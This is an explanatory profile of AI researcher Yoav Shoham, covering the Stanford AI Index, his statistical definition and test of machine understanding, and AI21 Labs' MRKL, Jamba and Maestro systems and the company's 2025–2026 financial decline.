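Shoham chaired the Index for its 2018 and 2019 reports. His website and Stanford Engineering profile still describe him as chairing it, but both are out of date. *Yoav Shoham on What Machines Understand About Us*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Aleph, accurately describes him as "founding chair". He probably handed over soon after the 2019 report, since *People of AI Index* lists Clark as co-chair from 2019 to 2024. That list comes from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, which now publishes the Index. In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) named Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California as co-chairs, with Shoham remaining on the committee.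 By late November, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce had replaced Perrault.

The ninth edition came out in April 2026 and runs to 423 pages, according to SRI (2026). It has chapters on medicine, education, public opinion and government policy as well as research and performance. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) records a rise from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. The editors warn that this comparison probably understates China's spending because it leaves out money from government funds, one of the gaps Shoham pointed out in 2017.

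Gil and Perrault also acknowledge weaknesses in the tests the Index relies on. Many benchmarks are "saturating", meaning the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. The leading companies disclose less than they used to, and independent testers don't always get the results that developers report. This is a serious problem for the Index because much of what it publishes is other people's measurements. Its committee also includes people from companies that build AI, including Shoham. HAI calls the Index independent, and the committee's broad membership brings expertise, but readers may reasonably want to know who chose the measures.

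### Can a machine understand?

Even a reliable benchmark doesn't settle what a good score shows about the machine. Shoham had long been interested in this question. The publications list on his website includes an unpublished 2002 piece called "Searle and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance" and a 2009 column on whether computers can think or feel.

The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that running a program can't amount to understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the answer the rules give, and passes it back. The people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this man does.

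In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the related argument that a language model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because it has access to the form of language but not to the things people talk about or what they want to achieve by talking. Their example is an octopus that taps a cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk but can't help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear.

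Shoham took the other side in a seminar in May 2023. Stanford HAI's announcement of the talk sums up his position in three "spoilers": he agrees with Alan Turing that one should judge a machine by its answers; LLMs "as currently built" are "necessary but not sufficient"; and the question is more interesting than the answer.

He worked the position out with Leyton-Brown, his textbook co-author, who was also at AI21 Labs by then. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, sympathize with the skeptics' intuitions but think their arguments depend on vague terms. If a machine needs "semantics", for instance, would it be enough to link its words to entries in a database? And if one person asserts that understanding requires a model of the world and another denies it, they ask, "can we go have lunch now?" They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom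 the meaning of a concept lies entirely in its practical effects. If everything an agent does fits the claim that it understands, we should accept the claim. (An agent here is any person or machine that answers questions.)

This doesn't refute Searle. The man in his room would pass any test of answers, and Searle would still deny that the man understands. The two sides disagree about what "understanding" means, so no experiment could settle the dispute. The dispute with Bender and Koller is easier to settle, because their octopus eventually gives answers that reveal it doesn't understand, and a sufficiently thorough test should detect a system like that.

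### A passing grade and almost no ridiculous answers

Nobody simply understands, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out. One understands arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore begin with a *scope*: a set of questions, together with a probability for each that a tester will ask it. The set should include natural rephrasings, so that an agent can't pass by learning particular wordings. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*. An agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

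1. Its average score, weighted by the probabilities of the questions, is at least a passing grade, such as 0.7.
2. The probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a randomly drawn question is at most some very low limit, such as 0.001.

"I don't know" is an allowed answer, and its score depends on the question. It may score 0 when the question is what 1 plus 1 equals, but in 2024 it was an excellent answer to whether P equals NP, then a famous open problem in computer science. The limit on ridiculous answers is above zero because even people who understand a subject occasionally say something absurd about it, and because no finite test could show that an agent never will.

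Most interesting scopes are far too large to test in full, so the tester draws questions at random. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the agent answers *n* questions without a ridiculous answer. If its true rate of ridiculous answers were *r*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The tester wants a run so long that an agent with a rate of 0.1% would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

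0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

After 2,995 answers without a ridiculous one, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of ridiculous answers is below 0.1%. The upper bound is 0.30% after 1,000 such answers and 0.03% after 10,000. A system can still pass with a few ridiculous answers, since three in 10,000 give an upper bound of 0.094%.

Establishing the average takes far fewer questions. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. A test can also be inconclusive. An agent that gives one ridiculous answer in 100 may have been unlucky, but if it gives ten in 1,000, the tester can fail it. The calculations use a statistical result called the Chernoff bound, which is especially tight for rates near zero. To establish a limit of about 0.05%, the simpler Hoeffding bound would require millions of questions,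 while the Chernoff bound requires fewer than 10,000.

Even so, the test is expensive. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb when checking for ridiculous answers. If people have to judge the answers at $10 each, the test costs $100,000, and the tester has to start again whenever the developer retrains the model.

### What an explanation is worth

Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent explains the procedure it uses to multiply. If the procedure is correct, the tester can give the agent credit for every multiplication question without asking any more of them. To keep the overall rate of ridiculous answers below 0.1%, the agent now needs a rate below 0.2% on literature, and about 1,500 literature answers with no ridiculous ones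 among them are enough to establish that.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that the saving depends on two assumptions: that the agent really used the procedure it gave, and that it would use it reliably on every question to which it applies. Their example shows why an explanation in ordinary prose isn't enough. In November 2023 they gave ChatGPT a puzzle about time intervals, a subject for which Shoham and Joseph Halpern had designed a logic in the 1980s. Event B took place during A, while C began after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C began first, which the facts don't settle. ChatGPT first put B before C, with a step-by-step explanation. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologized and put C before B, with another explanation. A program that the agent writes and then runs is better evidence because the program produces the answer, though the agent still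 has to recognize when to use it.

Whoever chooses the questions also strongly influences the result. With a limit of 0.1%, an agent could give a ridiculous answer to every question of a kind that made up only 0.05% of the scope and still pass. Common sense could also go untested, because people may not think to ask about things that are obvious to them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham doubt that this is serious, since an agent without common sense should eventually fail on harder questions, but they advise testers to watch for it. They would also let users add to the list of ridiculous answers after the fact, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

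### General intelligence and the verdict of 2024

When the first AI Index came out, Shoham said that computers lacked the common sense or general intelligence "of even a 5-year-old". By 2024 he and Leyton-Brown were calling artificial general intelligence an "ill-defined" term. That fits their framework, in which a claim to understand means little until somebody specifies the questions. But they see no barrier in principle to a machine with human-level understanding, and they quote Turing's view that one can't set bounds on what machines might imitate. They write that "time will tell" whether anyone will build one.

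They are also undecided whether larger models and better data will be enough, or whether developers will have to combine LLMs with the explicit data structures and algorithms of older AI. Shoham was more definite in 2023, when he said that LLMs were necessary but not sufficient. His remark can only be a prediction about engineering, because under the 2024 definition it doesn't matter how a machine arrives at its answers.

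In June 2024 they concluded that LLMs could pass the test on very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, but did not understand any nontrivial domain. They based this on general experience and the ChatGPT example, and didn't run their own test on a model, or on people for comparison. This conclusion was plausible at the time, but by late 2026 models were proving theorems that had been open for decades and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It would be hard to argue that these models fail in every nontrivial domain.

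But feats like these are weak evidence that a system meets the second condition, because a brilliant system can still give an absurd answer once in every few hundred. Performance also remains uneven. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that a Google model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analog clocks was right only 50.1% of the time. Under Shoham's definition, a model can understand competition mathematics without understanding clock faces, because they are different scopes.

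## AI21 Labs and the case for reliable language models

Shoham found his first co-founder through a coding program. After returning to Israel he had started WeCode, which trains programmers from underrepresented communities, and one of its participants suggested that he meet her boyfriend, Ori Goshen. The two decided to start a company and invited Amnon Shashua, a computer science professor whom Shoham knew from Stanford and who had founded Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shashua agreed on condition that he would take an active part and not merely invest. Shoham tells the story in CTech's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, an interview from April 2026. (CTech is the English-language site of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist.)

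In the same interview he said that they founded AI21 in 2017 on a thesis about "deep statistical learning", and that "today" the company understands that language models are necessary but not sufficient. But AI21 had already published a version of the second idea by 2022, arguing that neural networks are essential, that explicit procedures should handle some tasks, and that a good system has to connect the two. The idea also fits Shoham's 2016 defense of knowledge representation.

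The company's first product, released in October 2020, was Wordtune, a writing assistant that suggests other ways to phrase a sentence. In August 2021, the company released Jurassic-1, a large language model that other developers could build on.

### A calculator behind the language model

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes how to connect the two kinds of computation. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for "Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language". The paper's 17 authors included Shoham and Shashua, as well as Leyton-Brown, who had worked with Shoham on auctions, and Tennenholtz, who had worked with him on traffic laws for robots.

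Karpas and colleagues began with what language models couldn't do. A trained model has no access to today's exchange rate or the names in a company's client database. Language models were also bad at some kinds of reasoning. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, and AI21's own Jurassic-1 could add two-digit numbers but gave confident nonsense for four-digit ones. They expected larger models to improve without ever reaching "the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s". Teaching a model each new skill by further training wasn't a good solution either, because the model tended to lose old skills.

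A MRKL system has a set of modules, called experts, and a router, a neural network that sends each query to the expert best able to answer it. Some experts are language models, and others are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a link to a database. If no expert fits, the query goes to a general-purpose language model. To add a skill, developers add an expert and retrain only the router.

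Suppose a user asks, "How much is twenty seven plus thirteen?" The router classifies this as arithmetic and chooses the calculator. It must also extract the operation (addition) and the two numbers (27 and 13) and pass them on in a form the calculator accepts. The calculator adds them without error and returns 40, and the user can find out where the answer came from. The only difficulty is the translation, which gets harder as the wording gets looser. For example, recognizing a subtraction in "I dropped one ball" requires some knowledge about balls.

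Karpas and colleagues tested this translation step in Jurassic-X, AI21's MRKL system. They left a 7-billion-parameter version of Jurassic-1 unchanged and trained only ten artificial "words" placed before each question. For addition, they trained on 40 sums of single-digit numbers and tested on the other 41, plus 50 random problems for each length from two to nine digits.

Jurassic-X got all 50 problems right. GPT-3, working without a calculator, had scored 100% on two-digit sums, 80.4% on three-digit sums, 25.5% on four-digit sums and 9.3% on five-digit sums. The comparison is uneven because GPT-3 had to do the sum and Jurassic-X only had to copy two numbers correctly, but it does show how much the calculator helps. Fifty problems are also rather few for a claim about reliability. By the method Leyton-Brown and Shoham published two years later, 50 correct answers in a row rule out only error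 rates above about 6%.

The system did worse in other experiments in the paper. When the training examples had numbers written as digits and the test had them written as words, accuracy fell to 15.6%. Training on words fixed this, and the system then handled digits as well. After training on single operations, it solved most two-step problems but got only 1% right when it had to add a number to a product, as in "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". Every one of these errors came from the router, which had passed the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operations. A tool can therefore make one step exact, but the system will still fail when the router gives the tool the wrong input.

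### Jamba and long documents

AI21 was selling mainly to companies by the time it released Jamba in March 2024, and companies often need a model to read very long documents. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" layers compare each new piece of text with everything before it. These layers store data about every earlier piece, so they use more memory as the document gets longer. Mamba, a newer architecture developed outside AI21, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which saves memory but can lose detail.

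In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) combined the two, using one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so only 4 of Jamba's 32 layers need the growing store. For a text of 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the store takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a model of similar size. With 128,000 tokens, Jamba produced text three times as fast as Mixtral. Its test scores were mostly close to Mixtral's but sometimes a few points lower, such as 67.4 compared with 70.6 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Lieber and colleagues, including Shoham, reported such scores warily because they thought benchmarks only partly reflect what matters in real use and encourage developers to game them. *Jamba-1.5*, published in August 2024, described two models that again needed roughly a tenth of the memory of their rivals.

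### How Maestro chooses

Jamba processed long texts more efficiently but did not make the answers more trustworthy. AI21 built Maestro to do that and launched it in March 2025. Users can list their requirements for an answer separately, such as keeping a product description under 200 words and mentioning the warranty. According to AI21's *Walkthrough guide*, Maestro generates a response, scores it on each requirement, and fixes what fell short.

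By 2026 AI21 was presenting Maestro mainly as a way to optimize agents. In this context an agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to carry out a task. Its developer has to choose a model for each step, the tools, the number of attempts and the checks on the result. If an agent has five steps and there are four models to choose from, that already makes 1,024 combinations, before anyone has chosen a tool or a check. As AI21 described it in May 2026, in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, Maestro deals with this in two stages:

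1. It learns to predict what each configuration will cost and how likely it is to succeed.
2. It runs simulations to find the combination of models and tools that gives the most accurate results at a reasonable cost.

There is usually no single best configuration. Suppose configuration A costs 2 cents per task and succeeds 80% of the time, B costs 5 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, and C costs 6 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. C is worse than B in both respects, which leaves A and B. B is worth its extra 3 cents if a failure costs more than 20 cents. Plushcap's *Reaching SOTA without breaking the bank*, a summary of an AI21 post, describes Maestro as mapping all the configurations that remain after this kind of comparison, with speed as a third factor, and adjusting its choice as conditions change.

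The approach resembles the program Shoham had helped train to pick the fastest algorithm for each auction. The premise also has some independent support. *Why your agent needs a model combo optimizer* (2026), from Columbia's DAPLab, notes that most teams run every step of an agent on the same model, usually the newest, and reports that in the lab's own experiments another combination can be as accurate at a twentieth of the cost. It is harder to say how well Maestro finds such combinations. The press reported an improvement in accuracy of "up to 50%", but that figure means little unless we know what the comparison was.

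### Agents and "agentwashing"

In July 2025, days after OpenAI launched an agent mode, Shoham complained in *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype* that companies were calling almost any automated process an agent. He named the practice "agentwashing". He thought the word should mean a system with real autonomy, not a script that strings commands together, and that buyers should ask how independent a product is, what its limits are and who supervises it. He didn't say how much autonomy is enough, although his 1993 definition of an agent, based on beliefs and commitments, had been exact.

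Shoham thought the hype concealed several problems, above all unreliability. For example, the automated support service of Cursor, a programming tool, had told customers about a nonexistent policy that limited them to using the software on one device. He concluded that developers should stop treating a language model as a finished product and build a system around it that tracks its answers, controls costs and can answer "I'm not sure".

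Google had also introduced a common protocol for agents to deal with one another, but Shoham pointed out that two agents can exchange messages and still interpret them differently. They may also have different goals. If my agent asks for quotes from the agent of a travel agency that favors one airline, I probably won't get the best deal. Shoham and Tennenholtz had left this problem open in 1995, when they assumed that every robot would obey the traffic laws. He again proposed contracts and incentives to address it.

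The article recommends Maestro by name, so it is partly an advertisement. But its caution was common at the time. Fortune's *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way* (2025) reported a similar mood at a summit on agents that August.

Shoham's usual example is a system that is right 95% of the time. That accuracy is acceptable for a student, he said in October 2025, as reported in CTech's *AI will become another employee*, but would be catastrophic for a doctor, and the problem grows in processes with many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step process succeeds only about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step process about 36%. Checks between steps can prevent this decline, which is why he puts so much emphasis on validation.

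In the April 2026 interview, Shoham said that people who promise utopia and people who fear the end of humanity both overlook AI's limits. He thought AI was overhyped in the short term, but that the hype might prove insufficient over the next decade.

### From a $300 million round to 70 employees

Calcalist reported in May 2025 that AI21 was raising $300 million, with backing from Google and Nvidia. For the rest of the year, people generally assumed that the company had the money. On January 1, 2026, CTech's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* revealed that the deal had never gone through. AI21's last completed round was in November 2023, at a valuation of $1.4 billion.

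This explains most of the confusion about how much AI21 has raised. World Economic Forum's *AI21 Labs* gives $336 million, and adding the missing $300 million from the 2025 round makes $636 million. The Calcalist reporter Meir Orbach published both figures on the same day in July 2026, the lower one in English, in CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*, and the higher one in Hebrew, in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים*. In December 2025, Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* had put the total at almost $700 million, which is too high even with the 2025 round. If that round never closed, the right figure is $336 million.

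Goshen and Shoham almost certainly shared the job of chief executive, though news reports also differ on this. Some give the title to Goshen, and at least one headline gives it to Shoham. Shoham signed his July 2025 article as co-CEO, and CTech still described both men as co-CEOs in May 2026.

At the end of December 2025, Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2–3 billion. Goshen told employees that both companies had denied the story, but said AI21 was talking to several parties, including Nvidia. Shashua told Bloomberg the same a week later. AI21 then denied that it had ever discussed an acquisition with Nvidia. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* drew attention to the word "acquisition", since large technology companies had started hiring a startup's staff and licensing its product instead of buying the company.

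The talks with Nvidia ended without a deal. By April 2026 AI21 was negotiating with Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI, according to CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through*. In an interview that month, Shoham said a sale was "not what we are working toward".

The negotiations with Nebius also ended without a sale. On May 18, AI21 announced that it would cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stop selling language models, which it said didn't bring in enough steady revenue. CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that the company would focus entirely on Maestro. Calcalist reported that development of Jamba had stopped too, though Globes understood that the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of the company's language models.

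AI21 calls its deal with Nebius a commercial partnership, in which Nebius will build Maestro into its cloud services, and counts it among contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reports a different account from Calcalist's unnamed sources, who said that Nebius was paying tens of millions for the team itself and that the engineers would move into Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. AI21 denied that it had been sold but couldn't say whether it would keep its own offices. The two accounts partly overlap, because a contract for software can also pay for the people who write it. Shoham and Goshen were still speaking for AI21 in November, which suggests that Nebius had not simply absorbed the company.

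Shashua announced in July that he was leaving the company and its board. He told Shachaf (2026), in *אמנון שעשוע*, that he had in practice left three or four years earlier and was only now making it formal. This is hard to reconcile with his comments to Bloomberg as AI21's chairman that January, or with Shoham's remark in April that Shashua had been involved in strategy and technology, though less than the other two founders. Shashua had co-founded another AI company, AAI, in late 2023.

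On November 5, 2026, Shoham and Goshen looked back on the crisis in an interview with Globes, saying they "went through five stages of grief in an hour" (Gilad, 2026, *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*). They discussed their mistakes, described the parting from Shashua as healthy, and talked about a new product that has Nvidia's support. Gilad counts four changes of business focus since the company began.

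### Why the business shrank

AI21 has attributed its troubles to changes in the field, the war in Israel and low income from selling models. Globes also cites the cost of competing with OpenAI, which had raised $63 billion by the end of 2025, and Anthropic, which had raised $46 billion. AI21, with $336 million, could not be expected to keep up.

But AI21 didn't have to beat OpenAI to survive. CTech estimated that annual revenue had reached about $200 million at Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells language models to businesses, and about $400 million at the French company Mistral. AI21 stayed at around $50 million or less. Cohere had also raised more than $2 billion, so funding may explain part of the gap. But AI21's revenue had hardly grown since 2023, while investors were funding almost anything connected with AI, and the $300 million round fell through only after that. Weak sales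 were probably more a cause of AI21's trouble with investors than a result of it.

The strategy may also have been at fault. CTech argues that AI21 divided itself between a consumer app and corporate software, and that it kept an expensive organization ready for a breakthrough that never came. Critics add that the company tried to educate the market instead of adapting to it, a habit they associate with Shashua. The charge of divided effort seems the strongest. AI21 worked on Wordtune until April 2025, when chatbots could already rewrite a sentence for free, and the Globes count of four changes of focus supports it too. The charge about educating the market is harder to assess. Companies do want reliable software, and some paid AI21 for it. The French retailer Fnac used its technology first for product descriptions and later for thousands of replies to customers. There may have been too few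 customers like Fnac, or AI21 may not have been reliable enough to win them, and the revenue figures fit either explanation.

### Whether the technical idea held up

AI21's technical idea has done better than its business. Karpas and colleagues were right that a model needs outside help with current and private information. The leading models of 2026 routinely search the web, query databases and run code. Shoham says that ChatGPT, too, relies on a system that decides which model or tool to use, which is roughly what the 2022 router did. *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026), a paper on agents that solve optimization problems, still cites the MRKL paper. But other groups were also working on tools, so it is hard to credit AI21 with the whole trend.

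They were much less right about reasoning. In 2022 they thought that neural networks could not do certain kinds of reasoning, which would need a dedicated process. Arithmetic was their test case, and they called mathematical reasoning "just the tip of an iceberg". Models now find long mathematical proofs by themselves, without a separate module for each kind of argument. Giving a model a calculator still makes sense, because a calculator is exact and takes little compute, but this is a much smaller claim than the one in the paper.

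The case for validation has held up better. Shashua made it in late November 2026, in an interview about AI's successes with old mathematical problems (Gilad (2026), *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על*). He argued that these successes have not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry because those fields lack complete verification. That is too strong for software, where models already do much of the work and tests catch many of their errors. But a computer can check every line of a formal proof, and no comparable check exists for a reply to a customer with a broken vacuum cleaner.

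AI21 was partly right, but this gave it little advantage because its larger competitors built tools and checks into their own products. It is left selling help in choosing among models, which customers will need less if one cheap model becomes good enough for every step.
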